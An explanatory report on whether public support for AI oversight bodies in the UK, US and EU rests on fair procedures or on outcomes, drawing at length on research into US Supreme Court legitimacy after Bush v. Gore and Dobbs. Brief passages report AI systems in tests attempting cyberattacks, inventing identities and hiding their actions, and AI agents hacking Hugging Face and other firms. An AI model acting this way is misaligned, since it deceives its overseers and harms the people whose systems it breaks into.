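# Whether Public Acceptance of AI Oversight Bodies Rests on Procedures or Outcomes

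## AI oversight bodies and what public acceptance of them means

An AI oversight body is a public or publicly mandated organisation that tests, audits or regulates companies developing artificial intelligence. Some are safety institutes, which evaluate AI models and advise governments, usually without power to compel a company or forbid a product. Others are regulators, which can legally demand information, restrict products or impose fines. Either type will at some point make a decision that much of the public dislikes, and either may miss a danger that later becomes widely known. Public support might then depend on how fairly the body did its work or on the results. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the bodies can do and what it would mean for the public to accept them.

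### What the bodies can do

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside government. Its staff test advanced models, study the risks, work on ways to reduce them and share what they learn with governments. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Eastern Eye now counts it among the few independent bodies with direct access to some of the most powerful models before release. Recent tests found AI systems attempting cyberattacks, inventing fake identities and hiding what they had done, all without instructions to do so, and developers are using the findings to strengthen their safeguards. However, others decide whether to hold a model back. As calls for regulation grew in October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path". It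 is also hard for an outsider to tell where the institute sits in government, because the government's page on it names the Cabinet Office while the institute's own website names the science department.

The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) confirms that by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department, and evaluates models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced deals with Google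 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can examine the underlying capabilities. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the intended results, so a company can presumably ignore a finding it dislikes.

One example of this testing is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The company Scale AI built it with the center and released it in October 2026. Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. The test measures this risk but doesn't determine how to respond to it, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that policy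 decisions must remain with the government.

The center is currently unstable. The Associated Press investigation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a division with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. A new director in April 2026 lasted only days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Two unnamed former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has also stopped publishing its research. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, the administration ordered the center to stop reporting publicly on model capabilities. The center still tests models and develops tests with industry, but the public no longer sees most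 of its findings.

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, can give orders. Since 2 August 2026 it has had enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act over companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind that can handle many different tasks. Its AI Office does the work. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lays out the sequence:

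1. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance material.
2. Where that material is insufficient, or where a panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
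3. Where it finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows it to require a remedy. At the mild end this means measures to reduce the risk. At the far end the provider must restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The fines apply wherever a provider is headquartered, and refusing a request for information is enough to incur one, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

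The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. In early December 2026, the Commission had yet to open a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two American developers it had been questioning. The powers are new and have hardly been used, so evidence of how Europeans would react to the withdrawal of a model they use every day has to come from courts, older agencies and experiments.

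### Legitimacy as something the public believes

Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a body has the right to decide and that people should accept its decisions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes the idea from the political theorist David Beetham: the people subject to a power widely believe that its holders exercise it "rightfully or justifiably". A survey can measure this belief, but the belief can be wrong, as when people trust a negligent regulator or despise a careful one.

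Philosophers often use "legitimacy" to mean something no survey could settle. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls a governance arrangement legitimate if it offers reasons that the people it binds could reasonably accept. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices "adequate" because qualified outsiders can review the evidence for a device and the advisory committees meet in public. Rost rates algorithmic risk scores in criminal sentencing "strained" because trade secrecy kept a state supreme court from checking how one such tool worked. Rost acknowledges that these ratings are one analyst's judgements. Legal legitimacy depends instead on whether a law grants the power in question, which a judge can decide against the wishes of nearly everyone.

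Moral and legal legitimacy matter in themselves, but an oversight body with a strong claim to both can still lose its funding. Abiri argues that voluntary compliance, cooperation and durable policy depend on public recognition as well as performance, and offers social media as proof. The platforms gave far more people access to an audience, yet people questioned the right of a few companies to set the rules of public speech, and the companies risked losing users and facing regulation. The example is suggestive, but it doesn't clearly separate recognition from performance, because many critics also thought the platforms were doing harm. Abiri also writes mainly about power that AI systems themselves exercise, and whether people accept decisions made by AI is a different question from whether they accept officials' decisions about AI.

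Public belief also affects an AI oversight body's survival less directly than it affects that of the police. The police need millions of people to obey them, while an AI oversight body needs the compliance of a few companies. The public mostly influences it through the politicians who set its budget and write its mandate, and all three bodies depend on those politicians. The British and American bodies also need developers to keep handing over models. The Commission can compel access, but Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. Politicians would have to vote for the money to employ them.

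The American case is a reason not to expect too much from public opinion. The AP's account does not link the center's loss of directors or its halted reports to any public backlash, and these troubles came as public anxiety about AI was growing, which might have been expected to strengthen the center. Members of Congress did start asking in August why the reports had stopped. Public support probably helps an oversight body by giving friendly politicians something to draw on and making it politically riskier for unfriendly ones to attack, but it will not protect the body if nobody in office uses it.

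### Approving, keeping and going along

"Support" for an institution can mean several things, and a poll that mixes them up will mislead whoever commissioned it.

Specific support is approval of what an institution has recently done, and it can disappear with the next news story. For example, someone shows specific support if they read that, before a model's release, the UK's AI Security Institute caught it hiding evidence of what it had done, and they think the testers did well.

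Diffuse support is willingness to keep an institution and its powers even when one dislikes what it does. Suppose the Commission orders a popular model off the European market, and a software developer thinks the order is foolish. If she would still oppose a bill to take that power away from the Commission, she shows diffuse support. Surveys measure this by asking people whether they would curb or abolish the body. Diffuse support matters more to an institution in trouble than specific support, which is approval of what it does, because specific support has usually gone by then.

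Decision acceptance is narrower, meaning willingness to go along with one particular decision. The developer in Lyon accepts the withdrawal if she moves her work to another product, but not if she routes her traffic through another country to keep using the old one. She may switch only because the workaround is a nuisance, while thinking the Commission should not decide such things at all. Researchers who record only acceptance could count her as a success for the institution, even though she would vote to abolish it.

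Conversely, someone may think the Commission is fully entitled to regulate AI and still fight this order through every available appeal. That is hardly a legitimacy problem, because appeals exist so that people can resist a decision without rejecting the body that made it.

### Procedures, and three things people call an outcome

Procedural fairness depends on whether a body heard the people affected by its decision, stayed neutral between them, gave reasons and allowed an appeal. Abiri relies here on the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research found that people become more willing to accept even decisions that go against them when the authority explains itself clearly and shows neutrality and respect.

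The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider before requiring a remedy under Article 93, and it can make the provider's promises binding. This gives the provider a kind of fair hearing, but the dialogue does not include the people who use the model, whose acceptance is in doubt.

A fair procedure does not by itself give a body the right to decide. Meta, the owner of Facebook, created a court-like Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri argues that the board can justify how Meta moderates speech but not why Meta should hold such power over it. A public regulator has a stronger claim to authority because elected institutions created it. But a fair hearing will not change the mind of someone who thinks the state should stay out of AI altogether.

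"Outcome" is a less precise term than "procedure" because it can refer to three things. Suppose the Commission withdraws a model because it gives novices real help with dangerous chemistry. A student who used the model to revise for exams has lost something she wanted. Researchers call this outcome favourability, meaning whether a decision gives a person what he or she wanted. Her uncle has never used the model, but he is angrier than she is because he believes that governments should never restrict access to knowledge. A free replacement would satisfy her completely but would not address his objection, which concerns values. The third sense is performance, meaning whether an institution achieves its purpose, such as preventing harm, whoever wins or loses from a given decision. The withdrawal may have reduced the number of people who obtained dangerous instructions, or they may all have moved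 to a similar model within a week.

These can vary independently. The student may lose her revision aid, agree with the principle and never find out whether anyone is safer. Performance is especially hard for the public to see because an attack that did not happen leaves no trace, and it is even harder to see when the body publishes nothing.

The distinction between an oversight body's performance and the favourability of its decisions matters for both interpreting evidence and designing such bodies. A study reporting that outcomes matter more than procedures may have found only that people dislike losing, which doesn't show whether they would punish a regulator for incompetence. In design, a body can work on its performance but can do very little about favourability, because any significant decision will disappoint somebody. It also has little say over most value questions, which legislators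 settled when they wrote its mandate.

### Contested decisions and visible failures

A contested decision is one that a large part of the public opposes even though the body did its job. The withdrawn chemistry model is an example, provided that the evidence was sound and the order lawful. A visible failure is a publicly known harm or lapse that the body was supposed to prevent or detect. Suppose a safety institute tests a model before release and reports nothing alarming, and a month later criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network. People would be upset that the institute missed the danger, and almost nobody would be upset about losing a product or about a principle.

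Fair procedures can clearly help after a contested decision, because the body can publish its evidence, answer objections and point to the appeal. After a missed danger, telling people that everyone received a fair hearing seems irrelevant and may even irritate them. An unpopular court ruling is much more like the withdrawn model than the hospital attack, so findings about courts may apply to contested decisions but not to missed dangers.

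A contested decision can later turn into a failure of judgement, as when a withdrawn model proves harmless and the body turns out to have been too cautious. Blame also depends on what people think a body was for. An advisory institute may warn that a model is dangerous, only for the developer to release it anyway. The institute has then made no mistake, but people who don't know that it had no power to forbid the release could easily blame it.

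AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that formal investigations could open that month. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the case. Someone who assumes the European Commission was supposed to prevent such break-ins will already see them as a lapse of oversight, while someone who thinks the law never covered them will blame only the companies. If the Commission eventually restricts a model that millions of Europeans use, the break-ins will also have led it to make a contested decision.

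## Why courts were expected to keep support after unpopular rulings

Most of what researchers know about how institutions keep public support after unpopular decisions comes from studies of the US Supreme Court. Its justices are appointed for life and often rule against the wishes of most voters. They have no police force to enforce their rulings, yet for decades surveys found that Americans of both parties were willing to leave the Court's powers alone. Scholars disagreed about why. Some credited fair procedures, others credited a loyalty that people learn when young, and a minority suspected that support had always depended on the outcomes of the rulings.

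### A store of goodwill

The political scientist David Easton introduced the distinction between specific and diffuse support in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965). He described diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill that people draw on when they put up with a decision they oppose. Davis and Hitt (2026) write in *Supremely Polarizing* that this goodwill builds as citizens give up some of their freedom to the state and come to trust institutions that follow the rules and act in the public interest.

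One bad decision does little more than lower approval, but in Easton's account, disappointments that build up over years eventually weaken people's deeper loyalty to the institution too. Davis and Hitt compare this to sports fans, who forgive a defeat but may lose their attachment to a team after enough losing seasons.

James Gibson, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, made a stronger version of this argument. Davis and Hitt explain that, in his work with several co-authors, specific and diffuse support are largely independent, so an unpopular ruling rarely affects diffuse support. Easton thought an institution must eventually satisfy people to keep their support, but on Gibson's account it can disappoint them for a long time, provided they stay committed to the rule of law and other democratic values. In *The Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court in a Polarized Polity*,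 Gibson (2007) found that support for the Court had not declined between 1987 and 2005 and was unrelated to party or ideology.

### Tyler's answer and Gibson's objection

The reservoir metaphor doesn't explain why some institutions have more goodwill than others. Tyler attributed the difference to how fairly they treat people. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents, and in later work, he identified four things people want from a procedure. They want voice (a chance to put their side before the decision), neutrality (the same rules for everyone and decisions based on facts), and respect for their dignity and rights. They also want to believe that the authority's motives are trustworthy and that it is trying to do right by them.

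How an authority treats people could matter even to those who lose. Most people can't tell whether a judge reached the correct result, so they judge the result partly by what they can see, such as whether he listened. Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind also argued that people infer from an authority's manner whether they count as full members of the community. A driver ticketed by a courteous officer still has to pay the fine, but she hasn't been humiliated.

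The theory fits police stops and local courts best, because people experience those procedures firsthand. Almost nobody has appeared before the Supreme Court, but Tyler extended the argument to it. He and the law professor Gregory Mitchell surveyed reactions to a 1992 ruling that upheld the right to abortion while giving states more room to regulate it. They concluded that beliefs about how fairly the Court decides explained people's willingness to leave such questions to it better than agreement with the ruling did.

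Gibson thought Tyler might have cause and effect reversed. In their exchange in the *Law & Society Review*, which began in 1989, Gibson argued that most people know almost nothing about how the justices work. People who already like the Court may simply say yes when asked in a survey whether it decides fairly. Tyler and his co-author Kenneth Rasinski replied that perceived fairness builds legitimacy, which then leads to acceptance. A survey taken at one moment can't settle the argument, because both accounts predict that people who think the Court is fair will also support it.

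Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003) returned to the problem in *The Supreme Court and the US Presidential Election of 2000*, after the *Bush v. Gore* ruling decided that election. They estimated that people's loyalty to the Court affected their opinion of the ruling much more than the reverse. This supports Gibson's side, but the estimate comes from a statistical model of survey answers, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

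People may also judge a court's fairness by whether they agree with the result, which would be a problem for both men's arguments. More than 86% of people who disagreed with *Bush v. Gore* thought the justices had acted on personal preference, while 80% of those who agreed with it thought the justices had followed legal principles, though both groups were judging the same hearing and written opinions. Persily, Semet and Ansolabehere cite these figures in *Bush v. Gore in the American Mind* from a 2001 paper by Gibson's team.

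This disagreement matters for the design of AI oversight bodies. On Tyler's view, a good hearing can win over people who would otherwise resist, while on Gibson's it will mostly reassure people who already trusted the body, and a new body has few of those. Experiments that vary the procedure while holding the decision fixed can distinguish between the two views, and most of them concern institutions other than courts.

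### How positivity theory works

Gibson and the political scientist Gregory Caldeira developed positivity theory to explain why the Court seemed unharmed by controversies. The theory starts from the premise that a ruling people like raises their opinion of the Court more than a ruling they dislike lowers it. When people like a ruling, they credit the Court with wisdom and ask no further questions.

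The theory explains the milder punishment as follows:

1. A controversy puts the Court in front of people who normally ignore it.
2. The coverage shows them a building like a temple, judges in robes on a raised bench, and lawyers who address those judges as "your honor".
3. These symbols call up associations that most Americans learned long ago, chiefly that courts are fair and differ from ordinary politics. This happens quickly and without deliberate thought.
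4. Thoughts about fairness are therefore already in mind when the disappointed person considers what to do about the ruling, and the urge to fight it weakens.

Gibson explained the third step on the University of Virginia School of Law podcast *Common Law Co-Counsel Season 5, Ep. 5*. He said that if someone tells him Russia is a great country, he immediately thinks of 20 reasons why it isn't. Seeing a judge's robe doesn't prompt him to argue, because there is no claim to dispute. He also recalled that in 2000 CNN portrayed the Florida courts as chaotic, then reported from outside the Supreme Court in hushed tones, as if waiting for the announcement of a new pope.

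He stated the theory most strongly in a piece for the Russell Sage Foundation, writing that any exposure to courts raises their legitimacy, even when the news is bad. In *Confirmation politics and the legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court*, Gibson and Caldeira applied the theory to Justice Samuel Alito's nomination to explain how loyalty to the Court shapes people's views on who should join it.

Some earlier evidence conflicts with positivity theory. Grosskopf and Mondak studied two 1989 rulings, one on abortion and one on flag burning, and found that disagreement cut confidence in the Court substantially while agreement raised it only slightly. Persily and colleagues report that the two researchers admitted their question may have pushed people to think about current events. Even so, positivity theory rests on the opposite pattern, in which agreement raises support more than disagreement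 lowers it.

### What happened after *Bush v. Gore*

On 12 December 2000 the Supreme Court stopped the recount of Florida's presidential votes. The contested decision made George W. Bush president, so it had unusually clear winners and losers.

The National Annenberg Election Study interviewed about 59,000 people between December 1999 and mid-January 2001, with new respondents throughout, so it happened to measure opinion both before and after the ruling. Interviewers asked about confidence in the Court to deal fairly with the election, which is close to specific support, and about confidence in the judicial branch in general, a rough measure of diffuse support. The table uses Persily and colleagues' breakdown of the answers to show the percentage who had "a great deal" of confidence before and after the ruling.

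| Respondents | Court's handling of the election | Judicial branch in general |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% → 32% | 23% → 21% |
| Warmest towards Bush | 38% → 58% | 26% → 33% |
| Coldest towards Bush | 27% → 8% | 21% → 10% |
| Black respondents | 29% → 6% | 19% → 9% |

The totals barely moved because the winners' gains offset most of the losers' losses. Strong confidence in the judiciary halved among the people coldest towards Bush, even on the question that should have measured lasting attitudes. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the samples before and after the ruling contained different people, and the later one included only 250 Black respondents.

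Persily and colleagues review other surveys from those weeks, which show the same split. Kritzer was already polling on the Court's job performance when the case arose, and found that its rating fell by 17.5% among Democrats and rose by 13.1% among Republicans. Yates and Whitford reported that support fell from 70% to 42% among Democrats and rose from 60% to 80% among Republicans, while overall support rose by 3 points.

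Gibson and colleagues, surveying in early 2001, nevertheless found little or no loss of legitimacy, even among African Americans. The disagreement is partly about measurement. They asked people whether they would accept major changes to the Court's structure and functions, and they object that answers to questions about "confidence" reflect reactions to recent news. That objection is fair, but they also conducted their interviews later than many of the others, when anger may have faded.

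Researchers agree much more about what followed. Mate and Wright compared the 2000 and 2004 Annenberg surveys and found that the effect on diffuse support had almost disappeared by 2004. In Gibson's own data, trust in the Court rose from 63.5% in 1995 to 78% in 2001, then returned to its 1995 level by 2005. But a survey by Persily and colleagues ten years after the ruling found that Americans still disagreed along party and racial lines about whether it had been fair, and that those opinions still helped predict approval of the Court.

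People also went along with the decision sooner than they forgave the Court. Gallup polled 633 adults on 13 December, when supporters of Bush's opponent, Al Gore, had few practical ways left to resist. Among those supporters, 61% said they would accept Bush as the legitimate president and 36% said they would not.

Gibson said on the podcast that five or six studies had all found that the ruling increased the Court's legitimacy, even among Democrats. The published findings are more divided. They do support a quick recovery, but the Court had had two centuries to build up goodwill, and the findings can't show that its procedures caused the recovery because no other court issued the same ruling with worse procedures or less ceremony.

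### A test of the robes

Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014), in *Losing but Accepting*, used an experiment to test the part of the theory about symbols. They asked American-born adults in an online panel which of three issues mattered most to them: warrantless government monitoring of internet searches, sales tax on online purchases, or automatic citizenship for children born in the United States to foreigners. Each person gave an opinion on that issue, and the researchers then told them that the Supreme Court had ruled the opposite way. Some people, chosen at random, saw this announcement framed by a gavel, the Court's building and the nine justices in their robes. The rest saw abstract shapes in a similar layout.

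Three-quarters of participants would support a constitutional amendment to overturn the ruling, 69% wanted to challenge it, and 43% wanted to remove the justices who had voted for it. That is more defiance than a real ruling usually meets, because everyone in the experiment had lost on an issue they cared about. Even so, people who had expressed more diffuse support for the Court at the start of the survey were more willing to accept the decision, with a correlation of 0.42.

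On average the symbols made no difference. They also had no effect on the third of the sample who regularly followed news about the Court, perhaps because its name alone brought the associations to mind. Among everyone else, the effect depended on how much they already supported the Court. On a scale of acceptance from 0 to 1, the Court's firmest supporters averaged 0.57 if they saw the symbols and 0.47 if they saw the shapes. People who had given no supportive answers about the Court averaged 0.34 with the symbols and 0.40 with the shapes. The symbols seem to have strengthened whatever people already felt, and in this less attentive group the sceptics outnumbered the supporters by 361 to 259.

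The experiment also tested whether symbols dampen disappointment. Among people who saw the shapes, greater disappointment went with less acceptance. Among those who saw the symbols, this link disappeared. Positivity theory depends on this result, but the evidence for it is weak because the researchers never asked participants how disappointed they were. They inferred it from how warmly people felt towards the Court just before the announcement, assuming that those with warmer feelings would be more disappointed. They adopted that interpretation only after the data had contradicted their original expectation, and they say they have less confidence in this finding. They also had no direct evidence that the symbols had made anyone think about fairness, and they measured reactions within half an hour.

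### The case that results mattered all along

Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston challenged the view that courts keep support after unpopular rulings in *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public* (2013). Earlier studies had found little difference between liberals and conservatives in their support for the Court. Bartels and Johnston thought this was the wrong comparison, because people disagreed about the Court's ideology. One liberal might see the Court as conservative and another might see it as fairly liberal. They measured how far each person thought the Court was from their own views, and found that people who saw a greater distance considered the Court less legitimate. They also reported an experiment in which a single unwelcome decision noticeably reduced the Court's legitimacy. Davis and Hitt describe this as a model of updating, in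 which people treat each ruling as new evidence about whether the Court will deliver what they want.

For *Chief Justice Roberts's Health Care Decision Disrobed* (2015), Dino Christenson and David Glick tracked changes in individuals' views by surveying the same people before and after the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling that upheld most of President Obama's health insurance law. The Court's legitimacy rose among people who came to see it as closer to their own views and fell among those who came to see it as further away. News reports soon after the ruling suggested that Chief Justice John Roberts had acted for political reasons, and exposure to those reports also lowered legitimacy. Overall support could still look steady because not everyone's views changed in the same direction.

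Gibson and Michael Nelson replied to Bartels and Johnston in *Is the U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy Grounded in Performance Satisfaction and Ideology?* (2015). They re-examined the relationship between ideology and the Court's legitimacy and found a much smaller role for ideology. They also noted that if legitimacy depends on giving people the policies they want, it differs little from ordinary approval.

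Stable overall support was most of the evidence the Court's defenders had, and it could not settle this dispute. Gibson estimated on the podcast that for much of Roberts's tenure, roughly 60 percent of decisions were conservative and 40 percent liberal. With that mix, someone who loses this year may well win next year. Average support would then hold steady even if every individual judged the Court by whether its rulings went their way, as Bartels and Johnston supposed.

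The better test is a group that keeps losing, and Gibson gave an example. Black Americans strongly supported the Court after its rulings against segregation, but a long run of adverse decisions under a later chief justice, Warren Burger, weakened that loyalty. Gibson likened loyalty to friendship, which survives one betrayal but perhaps not five in a row. This view is closer to Easton's than Gibson's earlier theory was. When the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, liberals had been losing fairly consistently for about two years.

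### What a new agency could borrow

Gibson says that researchers now apply legitimacy theory to central banks and other institutions very different from courts, so in principle it could also apply to an AI regulator. But such a regulator would start with only some of the Court's advantages.

| Source of support | The Supreme Court | A new AI oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Life tenure and distance from elections | Possible, with fixed test methods and protection from developers and politicians |
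| Reasons | Published opinions | Possible, if it may publish its evidence |
| Wins for different sides | Common for decades | Uncertain, and partly outside its control |
| Age | More than two centuries | A few years |
| Ritual | Robes, ceremony and a famous building | Almost none |
| Schooling in its role | Many people learn about courts as children | Almost none |

Neutrality is the most valuable asset a new body can have, and the standard is less demanding than it sounds. Americans can recognise that justices have ideologies without thinking less of the institution, according to Gibson, who addressed the question with Caldeira in *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?* People won't tolerate strategic, partisan manoeuvring of the kind they associate with Congress. A regulator can therefore probably admit that its experts made a judgement call about a dangerous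 model. It would have much more trouble explaining why its officials report informally to a White House office, as former officials say those at the American testing center have been asked to do.

An institution's reasons can help it keep public support only if people can see them. By halting publication of its research, the center lost one of the few advantages it could have shared with a court. Gibson would even put cameras throughout the Supreme Court building, partly because viewers would see the symbols. Cameras in the EU's AI Office would show people reading technical documentation rather than comparable symbols.

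Ceremony is a poor substitute for the missing history. The symbols experiment suggests that symbols of authority help an institution among people who already support it and hurt it among those who don't. *Losing but Accepting* also notes that in other countries even legitimate courts can't always get people to accept unwelcome decisions, and that young courts find this especially hard.

Publicity could also affect a new body differently. Coverage of an unpopular Supreme Court ruling reminds people of an institution they learned to respect long before. If the European Commission withdraws a popular AI model, many users will first hear of its AI Office as the body that took the model away from them.

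## How the 2022 US abortion ruling changed support for the Supreme Court

On 24 June 2022, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. States were then free to restrict or ban abortion.

The ruling went against majority opinion, so it tested the theory that public goodwill protects the Court after unpopular decisions. Its effects were also easier to time than usual because the news site Politico published a leaked draft on 2 May, surprising the public and even members of the Court.

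### How far support fell, and for how long

James Gibson had found over decades of research that unpopular rulings barely affect diffuse support for the Supreme Court. In "Losing Legitimacy", he concluded that *Dobbs* had reduced that support substantially, perhaps to an unprecedented degree. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, then tested whether the decline had lasted. He compared national surveys that asked the same three questions about the Court and counted the people who gave no supportive answers.

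| Survey | No supportive answer |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022 | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

Gibson calls the damage lasting because support in February 2023 was clearly lower than in July 2020, while the slight improvement since July 2022 could easily be due to chance. That improvement doesn't seem to have been the start of a recovery, since *The U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy* (Gibson, 2024) reports that support reached a new low in October 2023.

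Gibson also applies a stricter test of whether a ruling "lingers." He argues that people's reaction to a ruling normally becomes part of their general opinion of how well the Court is doing, and then stops mattering separately. A ruling lingers if opinions of it still help to predict diffuse support after he accounts for that general opinion. The separate effect of *Dobbs* was fading by this test. In 2022, disliking the ruling went with much lower support among people who had heard a lot about it. By February 2023, the statistical term for this pattern had shrunk from 0.43 to 0.15, and it lost significance once he added party and personal background to the model. The Court's support stayed low even as opinions of *Dobbs* explained less of it. Gibson suggests that people can forget why they lowered their opinion of an institution and still hold the lower opinion.

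An important limitation of his surveys, which he acknowledges, is that he interviewed different people each time, so he can't tell which individuals lost faith in the Court, or whether some regained it while others lost it. The Court also did much else in the sixteen months between his March 2021 survey and his first one after *Dobbs*.

### Who changed their minds

Surveying the same people repeatedly can fill some of these gaps. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues used a survey of 2,133 Americans from April 2022, shortly before the leak. They went back to these people in mid-May and again three days after the ruling. Each time, they also surveyed about 5,000 new people, in case repeated interviews had influenced the original group.

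Among Democrats, the Court's average score on a 100-point index of legitimacy fell by 6.5 points after the draft ruling leaked and by another 4.8 after the final ruling. Among Republicans, it rose by 3.2 points and then by 4.6. In the new samples, the total fall among Democrats was almost the same, at 11.4 points compared with 11.3. Support for adding justices to the Court and limiting their terms also rose among Democrats relative to Republicans.

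The Court's authority did little to persuade people who disagreed with the ruling. Panel members' own views on whether abortion should be legal did not change measurably, and their estimates of how many Americans supported legal abortion rose slightly after the ruling. Clark and colleagues attribute this increase to heavy coverage of the opposition, including polls showing that most of the public disagreed with the Court.

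*Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?* (Levendusky, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) combines 18 national surveys going back to 2005 with an eight-wave panel of voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin that ran from the 2020 election campaign into 2023. It found little sign that Democrats and Republicans differed over the Court's legitimacy before 2022. A wide gap opened that year and remained in 2023. Democrats had become more willing to reduce the Court's power and independence, which is a loss of diffuse support. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *‘Politicians in Robes’*, which summarises the study, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the Court fell from 68% in 2019 to 46% in 2022.

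Davis and Hitt date the gap earlier. In surveys that used the same six questions, they found few differences between the parties up to July 2016. By September 2020, Democrats scored the Court 0.11 lower than Republicans did on a scale from 0 to 1. Different organisations ran the earlier and later surveys, which may account for some of the change. But if the gap is real, it had opened almost two years before *Dobbs*.

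### Whether democratic values bring support back

Support for the Court had recovered after *Bush v. Gore*. In 1997, the political scientists Jeffery Mondak and Shannon Ishiyama Smithey had proposed that support recovers because of people's commitment to democratic values, a process called values-based regeneration. In their account, people who believe in the rule of law normally support the Court for that reason, but a shocking decision makes them judge it by that decision instead. As the memory fades, they feel the inconsistency of valuing the rule of law while rejecting the country's highest court, and they support the Court again.

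The theory therefore predicts that a shock weakens the link between democratic values and support for the Court, and that the link and support later recover together. Gibson found a strong link in February 2023. Adding three measures of democratic values, including belief in the rule of law, increased the share of variation in support that his model explained from 26% to 44%, a rise of 18 percentage points. Similar measures had added 10 points in 2020, so the link was at least as strong after *Dobbs* as before.

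He treats this as a possible sign of regeneration, but there is little evidence for it. No survey asked about these values immediately after the ruling, so nobody knows whether the link ever weakened. The link can also be strong when support is low, because people who care about the rule of law may still think better of the Court than other people do, even if both groups think less of it than they once did. The new low in October 2023 is hard to reconcile with the theory unless regeneration takes much longer than a year.

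Levendusky and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that knowing about the Court and holding democratic values no longer protected support for the Court as they once had. Davis and Hitt found that people who endorse the rule of law in the abstract support the Court more, but people who object to the executive's recent breaches of it support the Court less. The values that should rebuild support can apparently also reduce it, perhaps because some people think the Court has failed to defend those values.

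### An imaginary second ruling

In his October 2023 survey, Gibson tried to observe the two kinds of support changing. He first measured people's attitudes to the Court and to abortion. He then asked them to imagine that the Court had issued a new ruling, either legalising or outlawing nearly all abortions nationwide, and repeated his questions about the Court. He assigned the rulings at random, and about two-thirds of people got one they were likely to oppose.

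People who read about an unwelcome ruling were less satisfied with the Court's performance and policies (specific support) than people who read about a welcome one. Support for the Court as an institution (diffuse support) hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.01 after a welcome ruling and zero after an unwelcome one.

This result fits Gibson's view that approval changes quickly and loyalty slowly, but the experiment is a weak test of whether a real ruling can damage loyalty. The ruling was imaginary, and the whole experiment took minutes. Nearly half the participants gave no supportive answer to any of Gibson's six questions at the start, so many had little loyalty to lose. Gibson suggests that *Dobbs* may already have done whatever damage an abortion ruling could do. Davis and Hitt object more generally to drawing conclusions from such experiments, because Easton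 expected loyalty to decline only as disappointments accumulated.

Gibson's comparison of 2020 with 2023 suggests how that happens. In 2020, people who disliked the Court's policies supported it as an institution almost as much as anyone else did. By 2023, views of its policies and support for the institution were much more closely connected, largely because dissatisfied people had withdrawn their support. In his account, disappointments at first lower approval but have little effect on loyalty. They accumulate until a major event makes people reconsider the institution itself.

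### One ruling, a losing streak or a broken procedure

*Dobbs* could have reduced support for the Court because so many people strongly opposed the result, because it added to other defeats for the same side, or because the Court seemed to have broken the rules in reaching it. These explanations lead to different advice for an AI oversight body, so it matters how well the evidence can distinguish between them.

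Timing is the best evidence that a single result affected support. Clark and colleagues point out that the Court issued no other widely noticed decision between their April survey and the leak, so the fall of 6.5 points among Democrats in those weeks is very probably a response to the draft. The cause of the later fall is less certain, because the Court also decided divisive cases on guns and religion just before it published *Dobbs*. Gibson attributes the damage partly to the moral weight many people attach to abortion, and few decisions about an AI model will carry as much.

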